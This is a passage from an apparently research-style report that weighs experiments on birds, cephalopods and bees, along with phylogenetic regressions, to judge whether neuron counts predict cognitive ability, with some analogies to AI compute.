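Parrots can do much better than this in other experiments. *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (2018) describes Griffin, who outperformed both great apes and preschool children on tasks requiring reasoning by elimination (if the food is in A or B and is not in A, it must be in B). Griffin is only one bird, and the study raises the question of whether other parrots could do the same. But if one Grey parrot can do this, the species is probably less limited than its scores on the battery suggest. Krasheninnikova and colleagues are themselves unsure whether the scores reflect parrots' abilities or the way the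 tasks work.

Upbringing may be part of the answer. The ravens' testers had raised them by hand, whereas the parrots worked with ten familiar experimenters who had not raised them and with four strangers. If so, hand-raised birds are a poor guide to their species. That matters less for estimates of computing power, which concern how much a brain of a given size can do after a good upbringing. But a fair comparison would require apes that had been raised equally well, and these studies did not ensure that.

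A more basic problem is that the parrots performed at chance, yet did significantly worse than the primates tested earlier on only one scale. On the other scales, either the primates had not done very well themselves or the test could not distinguish good performance from guessing. Matching an ape's score on those scales is therefore weak evidence of a bird's cognitive ability.

The battery does not separate monkeys from apes very well either. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* tested macaques and baboons. Pika and colleagues report that chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial understanding and tool use, although a rhesus macaque has less than a quarter as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee. Human two-year-olds clearly beat apes on the social tasks but did no better than chimpanzees on the physical ones. A raven's similar score is therefore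 weak evidence that it is as intelligent as an ape.

### Crows and cockatoos that make tools

Making a new kind of tool is harder to explain as a trained preference, because the animal has to produce something that was not there before. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018) gave eight wild-caught crows a transparent box with food inside and a slot through which they could push the food out with a stick. All eight did this easily with a long stick. The researchers then replaced the long sticks with short pieces, some of them hollow, that could reach the food only if a crow fitted one into another.

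Four of the crows joined the pieces within four to six minutes of handling them. One succeeded on its first attempt, and the others after three, seven and ten failures. All four also joined pieces made of new materials, including drinking straws. Three of the crows had a chance to build longer tools from even shorter pieces, and one, Mango, made tools of three and even four parts.

Von Bayern and colleagues argue against the possibility that the crows joined two pieces by accident and then repeated what worked. The crows pushed the pieces together slowly and firmly, which is not how they search holes for food, and they took the finished tool straight to the box. They also combined pieces more often when they needed to. They started with a joined tool in 79% of trials when the food was far away and in 29% when a single piece would do, although the difference was statistically significant for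 only two of the four birds.

The behaviour looks purposeful, but New Caledonian crows use stick tools in the wild and inherit a tendency to poke sticks into holes, which makes this problem easier for them. Their skill may also be narrow. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, reviews growing evidence that they do not reason about causes they cannot see, and *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes the evidence for unusual physical understanding beyond their tool skills as uncertain.

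The comparison with apes also rests on little evidence. It relies largely on Sultan, a chimpanzee that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied about a century ago. Sultan joined two bamboo poles to reach some bananas, but only after more than an hour and a hint from a person who poked a finger into the hollow end of one pole. The crows were faster and had no hint, but one chimpanzee's performance doesn't show how well chimpanzees in general would do.

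Goffin's cockatoos are a better test of flexibility, since they do not seem to use tools habitually in the wild and do not build nests from sticks. In *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues (2017) gave 13 of them a straight piece of pipe cleaner, which they had to bend into a hook to lift a small bucket of food from the bottom of a tube. None succeeded on the first trial, but three eventually did. Two of the three had practised with ready-made hooks, while the third, Moneypenny, had not and made her first successful hook in her ninth session. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review from December 2025, gives similar examples from other parrots, including a captive kea with no upper beak that used a pebble to preen itself.

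*Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* (Laumer, Call and colleagues, 2018) reports nearly the same test on five orangutans, two of which made hooks without help. The success rate was 40% for the orangutans and 23% for the cockatoos, but the samples are so small that the difference means little. If the two species were equally likely to succeed, the orangutans would have at least two of the five successes across both species 43% of the time by chance. Their speed on a related task is stronger evidence of a difference. Four orangutans straightened a bent wire to push food out of a tube on their first trial, which no cockatoo did, although four cockatoos managed it later.

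Children find the hook task surprisingly difficult. About 5% of those under five solve it, and only half of eight-year-olds do, although four-year-olds given a choice between a hook and a straight wire usually pick the hook. The test doesn't show that Moneypenny is cleverer than a typical seven-year-old, and we should be just as slow to conclude from it that she is as clever as an orangutan.

Laboratories can get larger samples by pooling their animals, as Alessandroni, Altschul and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Challenges and promises of big team comparative cognition*. Pooling would help with comparisons between species averages, but it would not fix a task that is too easy to show differences between species.

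### What pigeons can do with fewer neurons

If the number of neurons limits ability, pigeons should fall well short of crows, because ravens have 17 times as many neurons in the pallium as pigeons. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017) checks this prediction in five areas where researchers had used similar methods on primates and birds.

| Area | Primates | Crow family | Pigeons and doves |
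|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | Macaques remember fewer coloured squares than humans | Carrion crows match macaques | Slightly better than macaques after long training |
| Following hidden objects | Great apes pass the hardest stage | Pass the hardest stage | Ring doves reach stage 4 of 6 |
| Number | Monkeys trained on one to four items can order larger sets | Good results on other number tests | Match monkeys after more training |
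| Recognising written words | Monkeys can tell new words from nonsense strings | No result given | Match monkeys |
| Recognising themselves in a mirror | Chimpanzees and orangutans pass; monkeys need training | Some magpies and a nutcracker pass; jackdaws fail | Can learn the movements but do not go on to use mirrors |

Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that corvids matched apes in all five areas, and that pigeons did so in three (memory, number and written words). The evidence in their review supports a weaker claim. It includes results for both corvids and apes only for hidden objects and mirrors. In the three areas where pigeons did well, they were compared directly with monkeys, and on number they fell short of chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can tell two quantities apart when they differ by about 17%, whereas pigeons and monkeys need a difference of about 36%.

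The mirror results depend on very few birds. Researchers put a coloured sticker under the beaks of five magpies, where the birds could see it only in a mirror, and two of them scratched it off. A later team, whose jackdaws failed the test, suggested that the magpies had simply felt the stickers. Güntürkün and colleagues reply that the magpies were also tested with black stickers, which were hard to see against their feathers, and that only coloured stickers in front of a mirror produced the result. This is a good answer to the objection about touch, but three of the five magpies still did not pass.

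Even so, pigeons did better than their neuron counts would suggest. They differed from the other animals mostly in learning more slowly and having trouble applying a skill to new material. For example, after learning to spot a change in one kind of picture, they could not easily do the same with other kinds. Güntürkün and colleagues therefore suggest that the number of neurons is a poor guide to what an animal can eventually do, but a better guide to how fast it learns and how well it applies a rule to something new.

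This is a hypothesis drawn from a handful of species, but it would explain why crows and parrots match apes in so many of these experiments. Most of the experiments record only whether an animal succeeds, often after training, so they miss the difference that extra neurons would make. The hypothesis would also mean that running compute and training compute can partly substitute for each other, since a small brain could reach the same result with more practice. The number of trials an animal needs would then be more useful to measure than its final score.

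The pigeon results also show the problem with treating equal scores as equal ability. Pigeons match macaques on short-term memory with about one twenty-fourth as many neurons in the pallium. The reasoning that gives ravens a sixfold advantage in efficiency over chimpanzees would give pigeons a 24-fold advantage over macaques, and would make them more efficient than most of the animals we consider clever. More likely, about 70 million neurons are enough for this memory task, and macaques use the rest for things it does not measure. The same may be true of ravens and chimpanzees. Ravens match apes on particular tasks, so a raven-sized brain is enough for those tasks. But the sixfold figure assumes that ravens and chimpanzees are equally able in general, which no experiment has shown.

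## Experiments on octopuses, cuttlefish and bees

Octopuses and bees extend the comparison to a much wider range of neuron counts than birds do. An octopus has about a quarter as many neurons as a raven, and a bee has less than a two-thousandth as many. Both do well on some tests of learning and problem-solving. If equal scores mean equal ability, capability per neuron differs by several orders of magnitude among these animals.

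### Counting an octopus's neurons

An octopus's nervous system has three main parts: a central brain, a pair of large optic lobes that process what the eyes see, and the nerve cords in the arms. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* puts 45 to 50 million of the 500 million neurons in the central brain and 300 million in the arms. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* puts 330 million neurons outside the central nervous system, and Lane and Clayton (2025), in *Towards an Integrated Study of Camouflage and Cognition in Cephalopods*, put 350 million there. These estimates leave between 100 and 155 million for the optic lobes.

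Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the three parts, which suggests that the arms and optic lobes do much of their processing locally. Each arm has 200 to 300 suckers, and *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* describes a cluster of neurons at the base of each sucker that controls it and the surrounding muscles. Barton and Barrett point out that an amputated arm continues to explore its surroundings in complex ways. The arm neurons therefore belong in the count when an octopus feels for a crab in a crevice, but probably not when it chooses between two objects by sight.

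Suppose that an octopus and a raven, which has 2.17 billion neurons in its brain, were equally good at some task. The octopus's advantage per neuron would depend on which of its neurons we counted:

| Octopus neurons counted | Number | Octopus's advantage per neuron over a raven |
|---|---|---|
| Whole nervous system | 500 million | 4 times |
| Central brain and optic lobes | 150 to 200 million | 11 to 14 times |
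| Central brain | 45 to 50 million | 43 to 48 times |
| Vertical lobe | 25 million | 87 times |

The choice of which octopus neurons to count changes the answer by a factor of 20. For a visual task, the fairest match is the central brain plus the optic lobes, because the raven's total includes the neurons that process vision but excludes its spinal cord. The last row compares one part of an octopus's brain with a raven's whole brain. If we counted only the raven's pallium, its advantage would fall from 87 times to 48 times.

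The vertical lobe holds about half of the central brain's neurons, and octopuses use it to form long-term memories, especially of things they have seen. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, cut a tiny block of it into 892 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced the wiring. Together with older cell counts, their results suggest that information passes through the lobe like this:

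1. About 1.8 million fibres bring in information, much of it visual.
2. Each fibre connects to about 12 small cells, of which there are some 22 million. Each small cell gets its input from only one fibre.
3. The small cells converge on about 65,000 large neurons, which carry the lobe's output.

The synapses between the fibres and the small cells grow stronger with use, so Bidel and colleagues think memories form there. A rarer type of cell combines dozens or hundreds of inputs and probably dampens the output. There are about 400,000 of these rarer cells, according to *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025).

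Each of the 22 million small cells has only one input. At the commonly quoted average of 1,700 synapses per human neuron, about 13,000 human neurons would have as many inputs in total. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that an octopus might do a lot with each operation even if its abilities are unremarkable for its number of neurons.

This layout, in which a few inputs fan out to many cells and then converge, also occurs in the mammalian cerebellum and in the mushroom bodies that insects use for learning. A fruit fly's mushroom body has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the octopus's vertical lobe, yet flies also learn to associate one thing with another. The octopus's extra neurons may mostly let it store more associations, or more detailed ones.

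### Cuttlefish that wait for better food

*Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell et al., 2021) adapted an experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait and get two. Smithsonian Magazine reports that six young cuttlefish took part, and the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* reports that two more refused to.

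Each cuttlefish faced two transparent chambers, one holding a piece of raw prawn and the other a live shrimp, which it preferred. It had already learned that the symbol on a chamber's door showed whether the door would open at once, after a delay or never. If it took the prawn, the researchers removed the shrimp. The longest delay that each cuttlefish waited out for the shrimp ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. When the symbol on the shrimp's door meant "never", the cuttlefish took the prawn without waiting, so the sight of a shrimp alone did not put them off the prawn.

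The researchers also taught the cuttlefish that one of two stimuli led to food, and then reversed which one did. The animals that had waited longest also learned best. With only six animals, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 to reach statistical significance, and one unusual cuttlefish can create or erase it.

Associative learning could explain most of this. The symbol for a delay comes before a shrimp, so the symbol and the act of waiting in front of it could both gain value, much as picking up a bottle cap does for Lind's simulated ravens. Waiting may also come naturally to cuttlefish, which spend long periods motionless and camouflaged and break cover to feed. In the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Fast-learning cuttlefish pass snacking test*, the researchers speculate that the ability to wait evolved as a by-product of this way of life.

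A cuttlefish's patience is a poor guide to its general intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge account, apes, crows and parrots are good at waiting for food, while rats, chickens and pigeons are bad at it. Yet pigeons match macaques on short-term memory, which suggests that neither waiting nor memory alone can measure overall ability.

### Octopuses that learn by watching

The best-known claim about octopus learning, from Fiorito and Scotto's *Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris* (1992), is that octopuses can learn by watching each other. The researchers trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one, using fish behind the correct ball as a reward and a 12-volt shock as punishment for the wrong choice. After 40 trials, these demonstrators chose correctly every time. Untrained octopuses then watched four demonstrations before choosing between the balls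 themselves. Most attacked the ball they had seen the demonstrator attack, and they still did well five days later, according to Down To Earth's *Not just any old mollusc* (1992).

Four demonstrations had apparently been as effective as dozens of rewards and shocks. This was surprising because the animal lives mostly alone and rarely has others to learn from.

Boal (1996), in *A Review of Simultaneous Visual Discrimination as a Method of Training Octopuses*, gives several reasons for caution. Untrained octopuses already preferred red, choosing it 53% of the time on the first day and 78% on the fifth without being rewarded for it. Two-thirds of the demonstrators had learned to attack red, so many observers were copying a choice they might have made anyway. The observers that watched an octopus attack white are much better evidence, because they had to go against this preference.

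Even those observers may have learned something simpler than "attack white". Seeing another octopus busy with a white ball could just make white balls more interesting, an effect called stimulus enhancement. The experimenters may also have influenced the result, since they presented the balls to the demonstrators on hand-held rods and an octopus might notice small differences in how someone moves the correct one. When Boal hid behind a barrier in her own experiment, she could not train octopuses to choose between two objects. Her tank may have been too small, so this does not show that other researchers' octopuses were reading human cues, but she found no experiment that fully ruled out such cues.

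Few replications of the study have been published. Boal mentions one with consistent results, but it appeared only as an abstract, without enough detail for her to assess it. *Lesions of the vertical lobe impair visual-discrimination learning by observation in Octopus-vulgaris* (Fiorito and Chichery, 1995) reports that octopuses learned less by watching after about half of their vertical lobe was removed. That fits the lobe's role in memory, but Fiorito also led the original study, so it is not an independent check. Lane and Clayton describe social learning in cephalopods as heavily debated and say that simpler mechanisms can explain all the current evidence.

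Individual octopuses also vary widely. *Unruly octopuses are the rule* describes a test of whether seven octopuses could remember what they had eaten, where and when, as cuttlefish can. One succeeded, while the other six relied on simpler habits, such as alternating between places or returning to wherever they had last found food. An animal can therefore easily collect food in such an experiment without using the ability the researchers want to study.

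### Bumblebees that roll balls and open boxes

Loukola, Solvi and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, taught bumblebees to move a small ball to the centre of a platform in return for sugar water. Bumblebees do not forage like this in the wild. The researchers then compared three groups of ten bees:

- Bees that had watched a trained bee move the ball succeeded in 99% of trials.
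- Bees that had watched the ball move by itself, pulled by a hidden magnet, succeeded in 78%.
- Bees that had only found the ball already at the centre, next to the reward, succeeded in 34%.

In the demonstrations with a live bee, three balls sat at different distances, and the demonstrator always moved the farthest one because the researchers had glued the others down. The observers could then move any of the three balls, and they usually moved the nearest. They did so even when that ball was black and the one they had seen moving was yellow, which exact imitation cannot explain.

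A simpler explanation is still possible. All the bees had already learned that a ball at the centre meant food. A demonstration could have drawn their attention to the balls and shown them that the balls move, and a bee setting out from the centre would reach the nearest ball first. The magnet group supports this explanation, since those bees did fairly well without watching another bee. But the 21-point difference between the two groups suggests that a live demonstrator added something, though it may only have attracted the observer's attention more strongly.

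In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) made the task harder. To reach a drop of sugar water under a lid, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. In colonies given access to the box for up to 24 days, no bee opened it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. Yet five of the 15 untrained bees that foraged alongside demonstrators learned both steps without ever getting a reward for the first one.

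The five bees need not have understood what the blue tab was for. They saw a demonstrator push it shortly before food became available, so they could have been drawn to the tab because they associated it with food. An observer that landed there and pushed would then have solved the hard part. This would also explain why bees failed on their own, since without a demonstrator they had no reason to associate the blue tab with food.

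Chimpanzees have passed a similar test. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, held a drawer open and put the ball inside. None managed this in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the technique.

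### How small a circuit can be

Chittka and Niven argue in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009) that many impressive feats need very few neurons. In their view, large brains often contain more copies of the same circuits, which add detail and storage but not necessarily new kinds of operation. A honeybee's eye has about 5,000 facets, while a human optic nerve has about a million fibres. Processing the larger image takes many more neurons, even if each one does much the same job. Barton and Barrett make the related point that complex behaviour does not require a complex mechanism.

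Counting is a good example. Vasas and Chittka (2019) simulated a network of four neurons that could estimate how many shapes were in a picture. It relied on a habit of real bees, which fly close to a picture and inspect the shapes one after another. A simplified version works like this:

1. One unit produces a pulse each time the brightness changes because the bee is passing a shape.
2. A second unit keeps a running total. It excites itself, so its activity persists between pulses.
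3. A third unit compares the total with a level set by training, and the bee lands if the total is high enough.

Suppose the second unit loses a tenth of its activity between one shape and the next. Its total after each shape is then

new total = 0.9 × old total + 1,

which gives 1 after one shape, 1.9 after two, 2.71 after three and 3.44 after four. A bee that has learned to land on pictures with three or more shapes needs a cut-off of about 2.3.

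This circuit design is less reliable for larger numbers. Going from one shape to two adds 0.9 to the total, but going from ten to eleven adds only 0.35. If the unit's activity varies randomly by a few tenths, small numbers remain distinct but large ones become hard to tell apart. Real bees have a similar limit. In *Evidence for counting in insects*, Dacke and Srinivasan (2008) trained honeybees to find food after passing a certain number of landmarks in a tunnel, and the bees succeeded only with numbers up to about four.

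A circuit like this could also explain a seemingly abstract ability. In *Why honeybees may be the key to better robots and drones* (Kahn, 2022), the biologist James Marshall cites evidence that bees understand the number zero. Bees that have learned to choose the picture with fewer shapes will choose an empty picture over one with a single shape. But an empty picture leaves the running total at 0, below 1, so a circuit that compares two totals would pass this test without a concept of zero. Nobody has shown that bees' brains contain this particular circuit. The simulation shows only that four neurons could be enough, which makes it hard to treat counting as evidence of a powerful brain.

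### What a small brain may lack

The same experiments can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that bees manage with a million neurons because they do relatively few things and do them roughly. The limit of about four landmarks fits this view. So does the fact that capacity in simple memory circuits grows roughly in proportion to the number of synapses that can change, which means a tiny circuit can store one association but not thousands of detailed memories.

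Chittka and Niven think bees have a broad range of behaviours. They cite surveys that list 59 distinct behaviours in honeybees, compared with 22 in moose, 44 in De Brazza's monkeys and 123 in bottlenose dolphins. These counts are hard to interpret because they depend on how finely observers divide up behaviour, and a list that puts bees well above moose probably doesn't measure intelligence. Much of a bee's repertoire is also inborn. According to *Cognition in Invertebrates*, short lives and specialised living conditions favour inherited information over learning, although life in a colony favours learning. An inherited skill still needs neurons to run it, but most of the training happened during evolution, so the bee can learn the rest from few examples.

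A bee-inspired navigation system shows how narrowing a task can save resources. Marshall co-founded Opteran, a company that builds such systems for robots. Its chief executive told Kahn that ordinary mapping software needs 5 to 250 megabytes for each square metre, while Opteran's system navigates about as well with one kilobyte. The company is describing its own product, and the figures measure memory, not FLOP. Even if they are right, the saving comes largely from not storing a map accurate to the centimetre. A robot that needs such a map for another purpose could not make the same saving.

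The evidence on transfer, or applying earlier learning to something new, is mixed. Loukola's bees switched to a ball of a different colour, and other bees that learned to match images applied the rule to new images. Both are cases of transfer, but the new problems were very similar to the old ones. A harder test would be to see whether bees that have learned to roll balls learn to open the two-step box faster than other bees.

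Individual skills probably need only small circuits, and small brains probably also have a narrow range of skills. Chittka and Niven accept that bigger brains offer more storage and precision, but they mainly dispute the assumption that this amounts to a different kind of thinking. Estimates of computing power depend on how much storage and precision a brain has, whether or not the thinking is different in kind. If each skill took 10,000 neurons and shared none of them, an animal with 1,000 skills would need 10 million, but tests of one skill at a time would suggest that 10,000 were enough.

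### Why one task cannot give the spread

Chimpanzees have about 28 billion neurons and bees about a million. If we treated learning to open the two boxes as a sign of equal ability, bees would have 28,000 times the capability per neuron of chimpanzees. The corresponding figure for ravens and chimpanzees was 13. The figure for bees is so much larger only because we divide the same score by far fewer neurons.

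The problem is partly that the tasks were different. Carrying a ball to a drawer and holding the drawer open is harder than pushing two tabs, and the researchers designed each box for the animal that would use it. But perfectly matched tasks would not solve the problem. The four-neuron counter can tell three shapes from four about as well as a bee can, so by the same reasoning it would be 250,000 times as efficient as a bee and seven billion times as efficient as a chimpanzee. Those ratios don't show how many neurons it would take to do everything a chimpanzee does.

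As with the ravens, success shows only that a brain is big enough for the task. This is still a strong result for bees, because it means a million neurons are enough to learn a two-step technique from another bee. But the 28,000-fold figure is only the ratio between the sizes of two brains.

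## Statistical studies of whether neuron number predicts ability

Any two species differ in their senses, diets and bodies as well as in their number of neurons, so comparing just two cannot isolate the effect of extra neurons. With test scores from dozens of species, researchers can check whether ability tends to rise with brain size, and how steeply.

### Correcting for shared ancestry

Most of these studies fit a line of roughly this form:

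score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*N*)

Here *N* is brain volume or the number of neurons, *a* sets the height of the line, and *b* is how many points the score rises each time *N* grows tenfold. If *b* is 20 and animals with 100 million neurons average 50% on a test, animals with a billion should average 70%.

An ordinary regression treats every species as independent evidence, which is a mistake when some of them are close relatives. Suppose two apes score 95% and 100%, and two lemurs score 60% and 65%. The apes may have inherited both their large brains and their good scores from one ancestor. The four points would then reflect little more than a single evolutionary change, even though plotting them against brain size would seem to give good evidence that large brains help. Anything else that changed in the same ancestor, such as a longer childhood, would explain the scores equally well.

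Biologists deal with this by adding a family tree to the model. In a phylogenetic regression, the more evolutionary history two species share, the more similar their deviations from the line are assumed to be. A chimpanzee and a bonobo together count for little more than one species, while a chimpanzee and a raven count for nearly two. An older version of the method uses the differences between the two apes, between the two lemurs, and between the ape and lemur averages. If the smaller-brained animal did better within each pair, only the third difference would support the claim that large brains help.

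### Self-control in 36 species

MacLean et al. (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. One was the cylinder test, the task with the transparent tube. In the other, the A-not-B task, an animal gets used to finding food in container A. The experimenter then moves the food to container B while the animal watches, and going back to A counts as an error. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of the scores. Brain size relative to body size had a significant effect among primates but not across the whole sample.

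Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and 23 were primates. Kabadayi and colleagues therefore gave the cylinder test to three species in the crow family, with ten trials for each bird. The table combines their results with the highest scores from the earlier study.

| Animal | Score on the cylinder test | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 cm³ |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 cm³ |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377 cm³ |
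| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 cm³ |
| Capuchin monkey | 96% | 67 cm³ |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341 cm³ |
| Coyote | 95% | 85 cm³ |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 cm³ |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 cm³ |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 cm³ |
| Dog | 79% | 87 cm³ |
| Wolf | 77% | 127 cm³ |
| Western scrub-jay | 77% | 2.9 cm³ |

Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas with about a hundredth of the brain volume, so one line cannot fit both birds and mammals. Among the ten bird species with scores, however, larger brains were still associated with better performance, and absolute brain volume fitted the data better than relative volume. The simplest explanation is that crows follow a separate line with a higher starting point *a*. But five of the ten species belonged to the crow family, so the trend among birds depends heavily on one family that has large brains and does well on this test.

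Close relatives sometimes go against the trend. Wolves have brains 50% larger than coyotes' but scored 18 points lower. Gorillas have the largest brains of the four apes but scored the lowest. These are only two cases, and the four apes all scored too close to 100% for their order to mean much.

Neuron counts should predict ability better than brain volume does, because birds pack their neurons so densely. Herculano-Houzel reanalysed the combined scores using neuron counts and found that they roughly followed the number of neurons in the pallium. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) tested this with 38 hand-raised parrots in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*. Large parrots have at least as many pallial neurons as crows, so they should have done about as well, but they averaged 45%. Great green macaws scored 59%, blue-throated macaws 51%, African grey parrots 34% and blue-headed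 macaws 33%.

The parrots' low scores may partly reflect the test, which counts any touch of the tube as an error, even one nowhere near the food. When Kabadayi and colleagues counted only touches aimed at the food, the great green macaws rose from 59% to 77%, while the grey parrots gained only one point. The parrots also improved over the ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning how the tube worked, whereas the crows had played with transparent objects since they were young. The parrots' scores are therefore a poor guide to what their brains can do, and the ravens' perfect score may partly reflect their experience with clear plastic.

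Smaller birds can score higher than their neuron counts would predict. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that great tits, whose brains are about 3% of the volume of a raven's, scored 80%. That matches the rhesus macaque's score and is well above any parrot's.

The A-not-B task produces a different ranking. According to *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, monkeys and apes were the only animals in MacLean et al.'s data that beat chance on it. Kabadayi and colleagues consider the task badly suited to the purpose. Each animal had only one trial, at most four bird species took part, and other researchers have found that New Caledonian crows do much better after being trained to follow a person's hand. With so few bird species tested, a failure to beat chance is weak evidence about birds in general.

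What either task measures is also open to question. In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, Beran (2015) argues that MacLean et al. did not test self-control in the usual sense of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Reaching around a tube only requires holding back a movement. Even if the regression is sound, it may therefore be about a rather minor skill.

### Feeding innovations in wild birds

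Kai Caspar and colleagues (*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*) know of only one study that uses measured neuron counts and corrects for ancestry. In that study, Sol and colleagues (2022) compared neuron counts for 99 bird species with how often each species ate a new food or got food in a new way in the wild, according to more than 4,400 published reports.

Such reports partly reflect how many people watch a species. Sol and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of scientific papers on each species, the size of its range, and whether it lives in cities, lives on islands or migrates. They left out owls, which feed at night, when few people see them.

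Birds with more neurons innovated more, especially by inventing techniques, even after adjusting for body mass. The number of neurons in the pallium was a good predictor of innovation, and the number in the cerebellum was a somewhat weaker one. The number in the brainstem, which is less involved in cognition, predicted it less well than either. Birds with more neurons per milligram of brain innovated less, because the densest brains tend to be small ones with few neurons in total. Dense packing therefore seems to help a bird only by increasing its total number of neurons.

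That may not hold for every ability. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* pooled experiments on how precisely birds and mammals can tell quantities apart, and found that the density of neurons in the cortex was one of the strongest predictors of that ability.

An innovation record is also an odd measure of intelligence, because a bold bird that lives on scraps has more occasion to try new foods than a shy one with a reliable supply of seeds, whatever their brains are like. Species with more pallial neurons also tend to spend longer in the nest, which often gives them more time to learn. *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task* links a long period of dependence on parents to good scores on the cylinder test. In AI terms, species with more running compute also tend to have more training compute, so a regression on adult neuron counts may attribute some of the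 effect of extra learning to neuron number.

### A survey that matched birds with monkeys

In a survey for AI Impacts, Tegan McCaslin matched the squirrel monkey with the blue-and-yellow macaw (3.2 and 3.1 billion neurons) and the owl monkey with the grey parrot (1.5 and 1.6 billion).

McCaslin searched journals for accounts of how these animals and others of the same genus behave in the wild, and left out anything that involved training or contact with people. She summarised the behaviour and removed, where she could, details that would identify an animal as a bird or a primate. Raters scored the "cognitive complexity" of each animal's behaviour against the others in the same category. They then judged, on a scale of one to five, how much each category revealed about intelligence.

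A pilot with eight categories went to 12 online workers and a panel of six people, including McCaslin and the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Chris Olah. The panel ranked the owl monkey lowest and put the squirrel monkey slightly ahead of the macaw. The final version had four categories and went to 104 online workers. AI Impacts reports a sample of 83 in its summary but 77 in its methods section, where it says it excluded people who misunderstood the task. It does not explain why the two figures differ.

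The table shows differences between average ratings in the final survey. A positive number means the first animal did better, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Category | Squirrel monkey vs macaw | Owl monkey vs grey parrot | Squirrel monkey vs owl monkey | Macaw vs grey parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.1 | neither uses tools | 3.7* | 3.6* |
| Navigation and shelter | 1.0* | 1.0* | −0.5 | −0.5 |
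| Social behaviour | −0.8 | −0.9* | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Care of young | 0.1 | no data | no data | −0.4 |

The monkeys did better at navigation and the parrots at social behaviour, so neither group was better overall. The animals with more neurons did far better at tool use, which the raters considered the most informative category. AI Impacts concludes that neither type of brain is greatly superior, and that the results weakly support the idea that birds and primates with similar neuron counts have similar abilities.

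However, the effect of neuron number came entirely from the tool use scores. In the other three categories, doubling the number of neurons within the same group of animals made no significant difference. McCaslin treated owl monkeys and grey parrots as not using tools because she found no record of them doing so in the wild. But grey parrots use tools in captivity, and both animals are warier of new objects than the other two, which could hide an ability they have. Much of the material on grey parrots also came from two sources by one author.

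Using whole genera also makes the comparison less precise, since the macaws in the genus have brains ranging from 12 to 25 grams. The evidence for trusting the raters comes from studies of people rating other people. Spouses' ratings of each other's intelligence correlate with test scores at about 0.6, and strangers' ratings after watching a short video correlate at 0.38. Nobody has checked whether ratings of unfamiliar animals are as accurate.

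The survey still provides some evidence against parrots being able to do ten times as much per neuron as monkeys. If they could, grey parrots should have easily matched squirrel monkeys, which have only twice as many neurons. The parrots matched the monkeys in three categories but fell far behind in tool use. This evidence is only as reliable as the records of tool use, and a twofold difference in ability per neuron would be hard to detect with any survey of this kind.

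### The dispute over inferring ability from a count

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argued that cognitive ability depends on the absolute number of neurons rather than on brain size relative to the body. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* extends the idea to AI models, which tend to do better when they have more parameters. One possible reason it gives is that a network with too few neurons has to use each one for several unrelated concepts, which then interfere with each other. The comparison between parameters and neurons is loose, since a parameter is more like a synapse.

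Avelino-de-Souza, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues call the number of pallial neurons the strongest known correlate of cognitive ability in vertebrates. Based on its neuron count alone, they place the minke whale between monkeys and great apes in cognitive ability, if its neurons are otherwise comparable.

Elephants are harder to explain, because they have larger brains than any ape but failed in MacLean et al.'s study. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues showed in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) that only a small share of elephants' neurons are in the cortex. In Nautilus' *The paradox of the elephant brain*, Herculano-Houzel suggests that elephants may lack the prefrontal neurons that such tasks require. But an elephant has over three times as many cortical neurons as a rhesus macaque, so her explanation works only if an unusually small share of the elephant's cortical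 neurons are prefrontal.

The argument became heated in 2023, when Herculano-Houzel applied the method to dinosaurs. She estimated their neuron numbers from the shape of fossil skulls and proposed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important mental abilities with monkeys and apes. Caspar and colleagues rejected this, and Jensen and colleagues then criticised Caspar's team. Jensen's team considers the number of neurons in the telencephalon (the part of the brain that contains the pallium) the best available guide to ability in living birds and mammals. But they agree with Caspar's team that nobody can estimate it reliably for a dinosaur.

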